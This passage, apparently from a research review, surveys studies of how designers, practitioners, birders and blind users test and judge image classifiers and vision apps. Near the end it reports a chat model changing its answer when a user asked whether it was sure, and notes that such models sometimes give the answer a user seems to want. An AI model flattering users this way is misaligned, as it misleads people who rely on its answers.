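Sam then guessed that any cylinder would do in place of an arm, and put the watch around a bottle. The model recognised it again. This is the most informative of the four photos because it shows that the model did not need skin, a hand or a sleeve to recognise the watch. One counterexample is enough to show that an arm is unnecessary, but it does not show that the cylinder made the difference, since the bottle also held the strap in a loop and changed the background. Sam could have tested the loop by buckling the strap and standing the watch up with nothing inside it,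 and the cylinder by laying the open watch next to the bottle.

He also never photographed the watch on the bottle with its screen off, so the series doesn't show whether the screen and the support have separate effects or whether one matters only when the other is present.

These experiments are still better evidence of understanding than naming objects would be. A person sees a watch in all four photos, so belief projection would not have led Sam to expect the model to fail when he took the watch off. All three of his counterfactual predictions came true. However, Sam chose which examples to share, and the interviews were not designed to count his wrong guesses.

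The first comparison also depended on the percentages. If Sam had shown the same photos to a chat model and got the answer "smartwatch" both times, he would not have found out whether the screen made a difference.

### Why one pair of photos is weak evidence

A model's answer can change even when the user changes nothing. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, took two photos of a water bottle about a second apart, without touching the phone. The photos looked identical to the naked eye, but MobileNetV2, a successor to the model in the students' app, labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle".

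Cidon and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room and used each to photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. The model's accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%. But for 14–17% of the pictures, it was right on one phone and wrong on another. Differences in how phones process and compress photos explained much of this disagreement. Saving the same photos at three levels of JPEG quality changed whether the label was correct for 7.6% of them. Wang and An's students compared screenshots from their own phones, so some of the differences they saw may have come from the phones.

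Repeat photos from a single phone gave inconsistent results much less often. On most of the pictures with inconsistent results, the model had low confidence whether it was right or wrong. On others, it was very confident on one phone and much less so on another. A drop from 82.3% to 29.1% on one phone is therefore probably more than random variation, but two photos aren't enough to be sure.

Repeating the photos would help. If the screen made no difference, the photo with the screen on would still score higher in half of all such pairs. With $n$ photos of each kind, taken in random order, the probability that every photo with the screen on would score higher than every photo with it off is

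$$\frac{1}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

The chance is 1 in 2 with one photo of each kind, 1 in 20 with three, and 1 in 252 with five. Ten photos would take Sam a few minutes. The random order matters because the daylight might change or his hand might gradually move closer. He should also lower the phone and aim again each time, so the repeats include the usual variation in how he holds it.

Repeating the photos helps show whether a result was due to chance, but it doesn't rule out other differences between the photos as the cause. Ten photos of the watch on the bottle would all have the same closed strap, so Sam would still need the photo of the buckled watch with nothing inside it. To learn about watches in general, he would also need to photograph other watches.

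### Editing the photo instead of moving the object

Editing a photo is another way to avoid unwanted differences. Wang and An describe the desktop tool with the movable grey square, which Mishra and Rzeszotarski built for non-experts who want to adapt a pretrained network. With such a tool, Sam could have covered his arm without changing any pixel of the watch.

Covering a region can lead to a different conclusion from the heatmap. The toy network with the labels "mug" and "spoon" shows why. Suppose that covering a square sets both feature maps to zero there and leaves the other squares unchanged, a simplification of real networks.

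| Square covered | Score for "mug" | Score for "spoon" | Confidence in "mug" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| Top left | 1 | 4 | 5% |
| Bottom right | 3.25 | 0 | 96% |

The heatmap for "mug" can show the bottom right square in red because that part of the image raises the score for "mug". But covering it with a grey square can still raise the confidence in "mug" from 73% to 96%, because that part raises the score for "spoon" far more. Both results are correct, since the heatmap concerns only the score for "mug", while the confidence depends on the scores for all labels. A non-expert who tries both without knowing this could reasonably think that one of them is broken.

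A grey square can also affect the model through its own edges, as Li pointed out. Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation*, built a browser tool that fills the erased area with imitation background instead. It runs MobileNet or a similar small network and can also display class activation maps. In one example, erasing the masts of some boats changed the top label from "dock" to "ocean liner". In another, the model still recognised a baseball player after the glove, ball and base were erased. The software has to invent what was behind the object, so it may introduce new patterns. The paper's examples show what a person could discover with the tool, but it includes no user study of what non-experts learn from it.

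Other tools let users choose which part of an image the network receives. Wang and An describe ClickMe.ai, an online experiment in which people mark the parts of a picture they consider important, and the network receives these bit by bit until it recognises the object. They also cite Evgeny Demidov's *Interactive Heat map demo* as one of their inspirations. It lets users draw a frame around part of a photo and shows the heatmap for that part. Users can move or enlarge the frame to see how much the surroundings matter. A warning on the page reads, "Unfortunately it is not clear what features give activations."

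With a phone, people can do things that these desktop tools don't offer, such as turning a suitcase around or switching on a light. Designers had already used phones this way for a different purpose. *Designing and prototyping from the perspective of AI in the wild* (Malsattar, Kihara and Giaccardi, 2019) describes an app in which designers attach chatbot-like replies to the objects that Google's image recognition service finds through the camera. Six professional designers tried the first version, according to the thesis *ObjectResponder*. The reported benefits were new ideas and a richer understanding of the surroundings. Even a wrong label can help with this, so these benefits don't show that the designers learned what the model could recognise.

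A later experiment suggests that many people change one thing at a time, as Sam did with his screen. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, gave 24 people mock-ups of explanations for a bird classifier. In one version, participants could use six menus to change parts of the bird, such as its wing colour, and the prediction and explanation updated when an edit affected them. In 61 of 72 trials, participants tried one edit and undid it before trying the next. Each menu had two options, which made 64 birds possible, and half of the participants found this version overwhelming. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one edit at a time.

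Twenty of the 24 participants said that editing was useful for understanding the model's reasoning at a high level. Yet their ratings of their own understanding of the model did not differ significantly between the editable, static and other interactive versions. The participants all had academic or research affiliations, some knew machine learning, and they had only about two minutes with each explanation. Because the explanations were mock-ups, the experiment couldn't test whether anyone had understood a working model. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people may keep editing until an explanation matches what they already believed. Sam could have done the same by rearranging his watch until he got the result he expected, although nothing in the published cases suggests that he did.

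### What the student study can establish

Wang and An call their app a technology probe, a working tool that researchers use to see what people do with it in everyday life and to get ideas for better tools. Three detailed cases are enough for those purposes. The cases show that design students without AI training can form a theory about a classifier and devise a sensible test of it with things they have at home. They also show where a tool could help, for example by prompting users to repeat a photo.

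The paper goes further in its conclusion, claiming that the findings confirmed the app's usefulness in supporting practical understanding. The study can't establish this, because nobody tested whether the students' beliefs about the model were correct. Jill's statement that her examples helped her is evidence only that she felt she understood the model. The order of the three activities isn't evidence of correct understanding either, since a student can design an experiment and draw the wrong conclusion, while another who has collected many ordinary photos may predict the model's output well.

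The other 27 students might also have had different experiences. Wang and An do not say how they chose the three, and students who had found interesting things may have been more willing to talk. Even a random sample of three would miss a misconception shared by six of the 30 students about half the time.

It is also impossible to tell what the heatmaps contributed. In the published cases, the students reason from labels, percentages and what they could see in the room, and never mention the red squares. They might have learned as much from an app without heatmaps. To find out, Wang and An could have given half the class a version without them and asked everyone to predict the model's output for the same new photos.

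Kim, Lee and Oh (2020), in *Understanding Interactive and Explainable Feedback for Supporting Non-Experts with Data Preparation*, did use comparison groups, though for a different task. They asked 31 people without expertise in machine learning to improve a classifier of three dog breeds by adding and removing training photos. One group received only the basic interface. A second also received interactive feedback, which marked misclassified photos and showed the current model's confidence scores. A third received explanations, including activation maps and a table of the five most likely labels, and a fourth received both the feedback and the explanations. Before and after the task, participants described what data someone would need to build an accurate image classifier and speech recogniser. A grader who didn't know which group each participant was in scored whether they mentioned using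 more examples and more varied ones.

Average scores rose in all four groups, but the rise was statistically significant only in the two groups with explanations. This does not show that explanations caused a larger gain, because Kim and colleagues report no direct test of the difference between the groups' gains. With seven or eight people per group, one rise can easily reach significance while a similar one just misses it. The accuracy of the classifiers that participants built did not differ significantly between groups. The questions were about preparing training data, so someone could answer them well without being able to predict which photos a pretrained model will get wrong.

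The activation maps may have contributed little to any gain. Six of the eight people who received only explanations said they used the table of labels most, and three of the eight ignored the maps. Producing a map took almost a minute, so the maps came from a second, fixed network and did not show how the participant's own classifier worked. One participant in the group with all the feedback assumed that if the map highlighted a person instead of the dog, the person had caused the misclassification. This resembles Jill's theory about the cables, but this participant used one network's map to explain another network's mistake.

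## Workshop studies of tools that structure the testing

The design students who tried a classifier at home chose their own photos, kept only the results they liked, and could not look up which names the model could output. Several research tools add structure to this kind of testing, for example by requiring users to write down what they expect, change only one thing between two tests, or sort the results afterwards. Most studies of these tools are workshops in which designers or other professionals work with a model for an hour or two while researchers watch.

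### How designers look for failures without a tool

*fAIlureNotes* (Moore, Liao and Subramonyam, 2023) began with interviews of ten people who had an average of 5.2 years' experience designing or managing products that use AI. Most of the methods they described for foreseeing a model's failures did not involve running the model. One participant read science fiction for ideas. Another staged "Wizard of Oz" tests, in which a person secretly plays the part of the AI. A person playing a model tends to make human mistakes, so these tests build belief projection into the prototype. Several participants released an early version and waited for users to complain.

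The researchers then asked each participant to test a real model for an imaginary app that teaches foreign words by naming the things in a photo. The model was DETR, an object detector from 2020. An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score, whereas a classifier labels the photo as a whole. DETR's labels come from a fixed list. Participants used its model card on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The card combines documentation with a tool for trying the model on an uploaded image.

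Each participant tried between three and ten images. One imagined a tourist in a French café and uploaded a picture of a croissant, which DETR labelled "cat" because "croissant" is not one of its labels. Another uploaded a picture of the solar system and got the label "balls". A third, who had heard that vision models do worse on people with dark skin, found that DETR missed a dark-skinned person in the top row of a picture. He then tried a face with many tattoos, which DETR also missed.

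Running the model taught participants something that role play could not, because nobody playing the AI would have called a croissant a cat. Their conclusions were still weakly supported, since the person in the top row may have differed from the others in size, position and lighting as well as skin colour, and one picture can't separate these causes.

### Writing down what the model should say

Moore and colleagues built fAIlureNotes to organise such tests. The user describes a future customer and a situation, such as a tourist on a walking tour of Berlin, and uploads suitable photos or creates them with an image generator. The user then draws a box around each object that matters and types the name the app should give it, before running DETR and seeing its output.

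The program pairs the user's boxes with the model's. The cost of pairing the user's box $i$ with the model's box $j$ is

$$\text{cost}_{ij} = 0.5\,L_{ij} + 0.5\,B_{ij}$$

where $L_{ij}$ is 0 if the two labels are identical and 1 if they differ, and $B_{ij}$ grows as the boxes match less well in position and size. The program chooses the pairs with the lowest total cost and sorts the results by four rules. In the paper's example, the user marks one taxi in a street scene and DETR finds two cars.

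| Result | Rule | Taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Paired boxes, same label | None |
| False detection | Paired boxes, different labels | The user's "taxi" and DETR's "car" |
| Missing detection | A user's box without a partner | None |
| Unnecessary detection | A model's box without a partner | A second car in the background |

The program also checks whether each of the user's names is on DETR's list and reports that "taxi" is not. The user rates how serious each failure would be for the customer. The user then groups similar failures on a separate canvas and writes down how the app should respond, for example by asking for a new photo when the picture is rotated.

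Users write down the expected result before they see the model's output, as in forward prediction, but here "expected" means what the model should output, not what they think it will output. A designer who knows that DETR will label a taxi "car" still types "taxi", because the tourist wants to learn that word. The mismatches therefore show how well the model suits the product, not how well the designer understands the model. Adding a second field for the label the designer thinks DETR will give would turn every test photo into a scored prediction.

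The single field still gives some protection against hindsight, because a user who has already typed "taxi" will find it harder to decide afterwards that they had wanted "car".

### Comparing the tool with a model card

Ten other practitioners (eight designers and two product managers) used both fAIlureNotes and the Hugging Face card in one-hour sessions. Seven of the ten had designed for AI before. Moore and colleagues randomised which tool came first. With each tool, participants had to explore what DETR could and couldn't do for the language app and come up with design considerations, meaning ideas for how the app should handle failures.

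| | fAIlureNotes | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who wrote or sketched design considerations | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average time per image (minutes:seconds) | 5:59 | 5:02 |
| Share of time spent in other programs | 1% | 24% |

The ten-to-zero result partly follows from how the two tools work. fAIlureNotes has a canvas with fields for groups of failures and remedies, while the card has no place to save or compare results. Five participants described patterns aloud while using the card, so they had formed general beliefs about the model without writing them up. One said that DETR seemed to detect only objects in the foreground.

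The researchers also gave a detailed walkthrough only for fAIlureNotes, which showed participants how to group failures and add remedies, and so what kind of answer to produce. Moore and colleagues conclude that the tool led to much better assessments of the model, but they do not report checking whether the patterns participants found were true. Participants did not have to predict DETR's output on new images, so the study did not test their understanding of the model.

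The patterns were also based on few images. At six minutes per image, a participant can test only five in half an hour. Participants formed 1.6 groups of failures on average, so a group such as "fails on rotated images" might contain only one or two examples.

fAIlureNotes can also suggest what to test next. After a failure on "taxi", it may propose "car", to help the user find where the model's ability begins. After a success with a cat, it may propose a cat at night. Only one of the ten participants used these suggestions, and four used a function that rotates, blurs or changes the brightness of an image. The tool thus changed how people recorded their tests much more than how they chose them.

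### Finding out which names the model has

While using the model card, one participant found that DETR did not recognise a cooking pot in a picture. He wondered whether the reflection on the pot or something else about the picture was to blame, and thought of looking for pots with less reflection and better lighting. DETR has no label for cooking pots, so it could not have labelled any picture of one correctly. He said that fAIlureNotes would probably have shown him this and saved him "a lot of headaches".

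In fAIlureNotes, 66.7% of the objects that participants annotated had names outside DETR's label set. The other published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much this affected DETR's results. Unnecessary detections made up 56.4% of the results, missing detections 24.5% and false detections 8.2%. If the remaining 10.9% were correct detections, the annotated objects account for 43.6% of the results (24.5 + 8.2 + 10.9), and DETR named a quarter of them correctly (10.9/43.6). Only a third of the annotated objects had names in the label set, so by this estimate DETR correctly named about three-quarters of the objects that it could have named.

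A user who sees only that DETR identifies a quarter of the objects correctly will probably conclude that it recognises very little. If they also check its list of labels, they can see that it usually recognises the objects it has labels for, and that better photos would not fix most of the failures.

But the check compares words, and people choose how specific a word to use. Three participants noticed that DETR often gave a broader name than they wanted, such as "person" for a dancer. That is a failure for a language app, but it doesn't mean that the model missed the dancer. The large share of unnecessary detections is also misleading, because many may have been correct labels for things that the participant had not bothered to mark, like the second car in Berlin.

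An app like the one the design students used could easily include this check as a search box for MobileNet's 1,000 labels. The check would not work for chat models, which have no such list. Moore and colleagues expected their tool to need a different workflow for models that generate their answers.

People can also learn what a label set is by making one. In *Addressing UX Practitioners' Challenges in Designing ML Applications*, Feng and McDonald (2023) asked 27 designers and user researchers, 20 of whom had never designed with AI, to propose a photo-based food diary. In two-hour sessions, the participants used Google's Teachable Machine to train small classifiers on 300 food photos, which Feng and McDonald had sorted in three ways: as "healthy" or "unhealthy", into three restaurant courses, and into five food groups.

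Trying different labels on the same photos led participants to question the labels. One avoided "healthy" and "unhealthy" because cultures disagree about what is healthy, and nobody wanted to use restaurant courses as labels. The training photos also gave participants ideas about where a model might fail. One noticed that the fruit class had only 14 photos and wondered whether 100 would improve accuracy. Another felt able to predict the model's answers just from seeing how the photos were labelled.

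Nobody checked that participant's expectations against the model's output, and the tutorial gives a small reason to doubt them. Feng and McDonald had included a dog photo that the model would mislabel, and only some participants noticed the error. Participants did say that the hands-on work had corrected their expectations. One explained that without it, you don't know "how often or in what ways it's going to error". Feng and McDonald also matched participants' ideas to 12 of 18 published guidelines for designing AI products. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these ideas came from using the model rather than from participants' general experience as designers.

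These lessons apply only partly to pretrained models, because someone who reuses a finished classifier did not choose its labels and usually can't look through all its training photos in an afternoon.

### Changing one feature at a time

Some tools limit what differs between two tests. The bird study by Panigrahi and colleagues compared this kind of control with simpler forms of interaction. Participants saw a heatmap, a set of concept scores and a set of prototypes in four versions each, 12 explanations in all:

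- The static version was an ordinary fixed explanation.
- The filtering version had a slider that hid or showed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- The overlay version named the part of the bird under the cursor, or marked where a listed concept appeared in the photo.
- The editable version was the one with menus for changing parts of the bird.

For each explanation, participants named the most and least important parts of the bird. Panigrahi's master's thesis, *How Do You Take Your Ice Cream?* (2025), which gives further details of the study, reports that participants used the interactive features in 214 of 216 trials. They found it easiest to connect the explanation to the photo with overlays, which they preferred to both the static and editable versions.

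In most trials, participants undid each edit before trying another, which isolates each edit's effect but leaves most combinations untested. Six single edits and the original cover only seven of the 64 possible birds. Suppose the original bird has a red crown and a red wing, and the model answers "cardinal" whenever either is red. Changing only one of them has no effect, so the user would conclude that neither matters, although changing both would alter the answer. Real classifiers can have this kind of redundancy, as Li's group found when separate regions of a photo each kept a network's confidence high.

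Panigrahi and colleagues advise allowing only one edit at a time, which would make such combinations impossible to discover. But it would help with working out which edit had caused which change, which 11 participants struggled to do. As a compromise, a tool could start with single edits and then offer a few chosen pairs.

The thesis breaks the results down by background, with six people in each group.

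| Participants' background | Confused by the static concept scores | Confusion cleared up by editing | Overwhelmed by editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge of machine learning or birds | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Machine learning only | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Birds only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | 12 |

All six people whose confusion cleared up knew birds well, and three of them knew little about machine learning. If the six had been chosen at random from the 16 who were confused, the chance that all of them would know birds well would be less than 1 in 1,000. But the thesis contains dozens of such counts, and some will look striking by chance. The counts also depend on what participants happened to say or do.

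Still, the pattern makes sense, because a birder can see at once which part has changed and whether the new species fits. People who knew neither subject were the most likely to feel overwhelmed. The pattern suggests that non-experts may learn more from testing a model on things they know well, as when a furniture designer tests it on chairs.

Editing cleared up fairly basic points. One participant, for example, worked out why some concepts in the bar chart were crossed out. The lack of a significant difference in rated understanding also needs careful interpretation. Participants rated the statement "It was difficult to understand why the model produced this explanation," which measures how well they felt they understood an explanation rather than how well they understood the model.

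Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, used a working classifier and scored the answers. Their tool, LAPEX, maps the training images as dots, with similar images close together. A second network, trained on the same images, generates new ones for the spaces between the dots. The user picks two points and moves a slider to change the picture gradually from, say, a T-shirt into trousers, and the tool shows the classifier's label along the way.

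Sixteen computer scientists used LAPEX and a fixed map without generated images. The classifiers sorted greyscale pictures, 28 by 28 pixels, of either handwritten digits or clothes. In one task, the participants had to work out how an image would have to change for the classifier to give another answer. They scored 63% on average with the fixed map and 90% with LAPEX. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 4 to 52 percentage points.

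Participants had the slider available as they answered, so the task tested whether they could find the answer with the tool, not whether they could predict the classifier's output on new images without it. LAPEX did not significantly improve performance on the task of finding the boundary between two classes.

### Misreading a confident answer

Adding ways to explore a model also adds output that users can misread. In another LAPEX task, participants ranked three regions of the map by how much they would trust the classifier there. One region held a single class, another held several overlapping classes, and the last contained no training images. Nine of the 16 participants ranked the empty region higher when they used LAPEX. The tool had filled that region with generated images, which the classifier labeled confidently.

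LAPEX displayed the classifier's real output, but people wrongly took a high softmax percentage to mean that a picture resembled the training images. Part of the shift could have come from the difference in subject matter, because each participant saw digits with one version and clothes with the other. But at least one participant said that the generated images had changed their ranking. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated images clearly and advise against giving LAPEX to nontechnical users in its present form.

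Feng and McDonald found a simpler misreading. Teachable Machine shows a percentage bar for each class, and many participants took the percentage to be the share of the picture that belonged to the class. One participant tested a photo of an egg with other food, got "100% protein", and concluded that the model had failed to detect the rest of the meal. The figure meant only that no other food group scored close to protein. This mistake is especially easy to make in a food diary, because a meal can be half grain and half vegetables.

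All the participants had described Teachable Machine as easy to use, which shows that ease of use is a poor sign of understanding. The mistake could also spread to users of the finished apps, since 22 of the 27 proposed apps displayed the class percentages in some form, 17 of them with the same kind of bar chart. One participant, unsure which reading was correct, planned to have users check the top label if the percentages were confidence scores, or to show the average make-up of a person's diet if they were shares of the picture.

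### How experts fare at finding a model's faults

People with training in machine learning also have trouble testing a vision model. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour with a classifier of ten bird species. Six of the practitioners had little or no experience with vision models. The tool they used combined heatmaps, lists of the features the model relied on, a table of its errors and a search function.

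The researchers had planted faults in the model through their choice of training photos. Every training photo of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no photo of another species did, so the model learned to identify the bird by the cactus. It learned to identify pine grosbeaks by the colour red, which works for males but not for the yellow females. It recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, and labelled the test photos of mergansers correctly because they showed water too.

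Two-thirds of the practitioners succeeded in finding faults. On average they found 3.5, and the best found seven. A fault counted as one if the participant also proposed a suitable remedy, and as half if not. The scores reflect some help, because the researchers discussed four particular failures with participants after letting them explore. The published plots omit three experienced practitioners, who found fewer than two faults because they did not want to study the model's features at all.

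Some participants found one fault or none because they lacked experience with vision models and did not know where to start. Hearing how others had used the tool was enough to help those who were stuck. This suggests that they needed a procedure, which a tool for non-experts could provide.

Correct answers reached for the wrong reasons were the easiest faults to miss. Participants started from the table of errors and considered problems in accurate classes only when a researcher prompted them or they came across one by chance. Someone testing a model on a phone is even less likely to look for such faults, because they have no reason to take another photo after seeing a correct label. A tool could prompt users to photograph a correctly labelled object again in a different setting, such as a toy duck on a carpet instead of in the bath.

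Other mistakes resembled those of the design students. One practitioner decided from a few images that the model relied on colour for most species, found more images that seemed to fit, and didn't look for other faults. Some proposed remedies for faults they had inferred from very few examples. All of the practitioners browsed the explanations already on the screen, but only half used the search function, which let them check whether a suspected feature went along with a particular error.

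The planted faults also provided correct answers for checking what participants found, as the known flaw in the husky and wolf classifier did. The studies of designers had no such answers. A simpler version of this test, with only a few planted faults and no requirement to propose technical remedies, would probably suit non-experts.

### What structure adds to free testing

Structure seems to help most when a tool supplies a fact that users can't see or keeps a record they otherwise wouldn't. Checking the label list would have settled the case of the cooking pot immediately. A record of every test also corrects for the habit of saving only amusing or impressive results. Both are advantages over what the design students had.

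The tools did less to help people decide what to test next. Only one designer used the suggestions in fAIlureNotes, and half the experts ignored the search function. With only a phone, Sam, the student who put his smartwatch around a bottle, came up with a better test than most of these participants. A tool meant to encourage such tests should probably build them into its main steps, since people tend to skip optional features. In the bird study, where the interactive feature was part of the explanation on the screen, people almost always used it.

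The conditions of structured testing can also differ from those in which people will use a model. In fAIlureNotes, participants mostly worked with generated images. An image generated from the prompt "taxi in Berlin" may lack the glare, clutter and awkward angles of a tourist's own photo, so designers would need to repeat at least some of their tests with real photos.

None of these studies compared free and structured testing by having both groups predict the same model's output on new photos. The comparison between fAIlureNotes and the model card comes closest, but the two differed in the canvas, the label check, the image generator and the walkthrough, so even a fair test of understanding could not have shown which of these caused any difference in the results.

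Groups this small can also miss real differences between versions. Vanbrabant and colleagues calculated that with 16 participants they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.75 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Panigrahi and colleagues found no significant difference in rated understanding, but with 24 participants they could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

These participants also don't represent non-experts in general, because researchers recruited them largely through professional networks, mailing lists and personal contacts, and many already worked with AI. The tasks also affected what they could learn, since people who choose difficult images to find a model's limits may not learn how often it fails in ordinary use. Balanced photos create the same problem.

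## Interviews with people who use vision apps on their own photos

An hour of testing is enough to find some of a model's errors, but not to learn how often it fails in ordinary use. People who use a vision app every week have much longer experience with it, and interviews can show what they believe about the app and how they check its answers. Most interview studies lack the model's actual results, though, so researchers can't tell whether those beliefs are right.

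Merlin is a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds in photos and sound recordings. It returns a list of the best-matching species, with example photos and sounds. For *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 Merlin users in July and August 2022, 19 of whom used it at least once a week. Seven knew little about birds, six could identify most local birds or had been birding for a few years, and seven were more experienced or worked with birds. *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports what the same 20 people thought of explanations.

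### What Merlin users believe about the app

Most participants thought Merlin was right nine or ten times out of ten. In 2016, one of its developers said that it identified good photos with around 90% accuracy, so Kim and colleagues consider the users' estimate reasonable. The comparison is loose, though, because the figure was six years old and left out poor photos, while the participants also used Merlin on sound recordings. The sample also didn't include people who had given up on Merlin after bad answers.

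None of the participants knew in detail how Merlin works. The five who worked with or studied AI had detailed guesses about its training, while two others did not know that it uses AI. Nearly everyone said they were curious about it, but many would not go out of their way to learn more, and one preferred not to "ruin the mystique".

The users knew more about how to get good answers. One participant had learned to give Merlin side views of birds in good light, leave out blurry photos, and raise the contrast of dull ones before uploading them. Four had tried to fool the app with sounds such as other animals' calls or their own bird impressions. Two had shortened a recording or removed the location to see how the answer changed. These tests resemble Sam's experiments with his smartwatch, except that no teacher had asked for them. The researchers did not repeat the tests, so it is unclear whether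 the users drew the right conclusions from them.

### Bird knowledge and the ability to check

Participants doubted an answer more if the species was rare in their area, or if it was one of the many small brown birds that even experts struggle to tell apart. Recognizing either case requires some knowledge of birds. To check an answer, some participants compared the bird's beak and markings with Merlin's reference photos. Others tried to spot a bird they had only heard, or asked more experienced birders. Four participants disregarded answers they could not confirm.

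The published results identify participants by number, so it is possible to sort these habits by bird knowledge.

| Bird knowledge | Participants | Described checking answers or disregarding unconfirmed ones | Said they could not judge how accurate the app was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Medium | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| High | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The table counts only what people happened to mention, so some of the others may also have checked answers. Still, the paper names nobody from the first group who compared two photos or asked a birder, though anyone can do either.

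One of the three who could not judge the app said it had been perfect as far as they knew. Another assumed that an app with so many users must be accurate. A third user with little bird knowledge trusted it because of Cornell's reputation. None of these reasons would help a user notice if the model got worse. People who know little about birds may also depend on the app more. The first participant, for example, did not know enough about birds to describe one to a search engine.

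This problem hardly arises with household objects. Ada, the design student, could see at once that her suitcase was not a forklift. A beginner with a photo of an unfamiliar sparrow can't spot a wrong label that way, however long they use the app.

### Expecting the app to struggle where people do

Knowledge of birds can also mislead users about the app's accuracy. Doubting its answers about small brown birds makes sense only if the model tends to misidentify the same birds that people do, and assuming that it does is a form of belief projection. Kim and colleagues point out that vision models often make different mistakes from humans, but they could not test this for Merlin because they had no access to its models.

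To prepare for the interviews, the researchers uploaded photos to Merlin and chose two real errors. In one, Merlin labelled a marsh wren "house wren", a mistake that even experienced birders might make. In the other, it answered "ruby-throated hummingbird", a mistake that the researchers say people would not make. The second error shows that how hard a bird is for people to identify is an incomplete guide to whether Merlin will get it wrong, though a single case doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

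The researchers also asked participants to imagine a sick bird that a vet could not identify. One participant reasoned that if neither they nor the vet could identify the species, Merlin could not either. Another was confident that Merlin would not mistake a baby hawk for a chickadee, a tiny songbird. Both were judging the app as they would a human birder. A participant who worked with AI considered the training photos, which probably included few sick birds, and concluded that the app might do "something crazy". This reasoning better matches how classifiers learn, although nobody tested the prediction on photos of sick birds.

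### What users wanted from explanations

Eight participants wanted Merlin to show how confident it was. When the researchers showed participants possible explanations, seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app, but 14 wanted to use them to get better at identifying birds. These aims call for different information, since learning to identify wrens doesn't help a user predict which wrens Merlin will misidentify.

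The explanations were mock-ups that the researchers designed for three real Merlin answers. Participants disagreed most about the heatmaps. Ten found them too coarse, and a common remark was "It's just highlighting the bird." One asked why the highlighted area was important, which a heatmap can't show. Another thought the heatmap explained the house wren error, because it did not highlight the white eyebrow that distinguishes a marsh wren. The mock-ups did not show how Merlin works, as the researchers had told participants, so the heatmap could not reveal the cause of the error, but it still suggested one to this participant.

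Participants found similar training photos easy to understand, but many complained that the photos did not show which features mattered. An experienced birder worried that beginners would miss the subtle differences between species. Many liked lists of concepts because birders also identify birds by their features, though some found terms like "white body" too general and others disliked the numbers. Fourteen participants preferred prototypes, which also single out parts of the bird.

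Participants preferred explanations that resemble how birders reason, but Merlin may work differently. Two participants asked whether the explanations would reflect how the app really reaches its answers. Another warned that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would harm people trying to learn. The explanations were mock-ups, like the later ones by Panigrahi and colleagues, so they could not test anyone's understanding of a working model.

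### When users can't check by looking

Blind people and people with low vision (severely reduced sight) use vision apps to read labels, find objects and check their clothes. Many of these apps now use multimodal chat models. A user who can't see the photo can't use a heatmap and may miss even errors that would be obvious to a sighted person.

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared users' trust in an app with the accuracy of its answers. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people used the app, which was based on GPT-4o. It described each photo in one sentence and then answered questions about it. The researchers checked the replies against the photos and found no false information in 91.8% of the first descriptions. But of 549 questions answerable from the photo, the model answered 56.6%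 correctly and gave some false information in reply to 22.2%. For questions about text and graphics, it gave false information in 34.6% of replies. Many of these errors, such as a wrong cooking time or medicine dose, were hard to notice.

Yet participants gave one of the two lowest trust ratings in only 26 of 446 completed surveys, or 6%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since each rating covered a whole interaction and some interactions consisted only of an accurate description. Low ratings typically came when someone could check the answer. For example, one participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould, and the model said no, but a friend could see the mould. Users also gave lower ratings more often when they wanted to read text, the task on which the model made the most errors. The researchers attribute these lower ratings to refusals and inconsistent ways of reading text,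 so the ratings don't show that users noticed the false answers.

One participant gradually stopped checking answers as accurate ones built up their trust. This can make a model seem more accurate than it is. Suppose 22 of a model's 100 answers contain false information, and a user checks 20 at random and finds about four errors. If they remember this as four errors in 100 answers, they will think the model is right 96% of the time. They should divide the four errors by the 20 answers they checked, but few people keep track of that number. Checking less also means finding fewer errors, which makes checking seem less necessary.

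The error rates are dated because the study used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They also depend on the task. In *ADCanvas* (2026), blind people asked an AI assistant questions about videos, and only 4 of 68 answers (5.9%) contained false information.

### How blind users look for errors

Blind users check apps' answers in several ways without seeing the photo. The 26 people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) tried apps on familiar things in low-risk situations, used their other senses, compared apps and asked sighted people. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe similar habits among six people in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*. One of the six doesn't care whether a soda is Coke or Pepsi but double-checks anything to do with medicine.

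Some of these checks can reveal more than others. One of the six interviewees scans a can's barcode to check the AI's description, which is a strong check because the barcode doesn't depend on the vision model. Another takes three or four photos from different angles and believes the answer "bottle" if it comes up three times. This works well against random errors, since a model that mislabels a random 20% of photos of an object will mislabel three in a row less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But if the model consistently labels a jar as a bottle, taking more photos will only make the user more confident in the wrong answer.

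A third participant asks the model whether it is sure. When challenged about a red shirt, it apologised and changed its answer to maroon. The change suggests the first answer was unreliable, but it doesn't show that the second is right, since chat models sometimes give the answer a user seems to want.

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) shows users where several generated descriptions of the same photo disagree, which can make them more sceptical.

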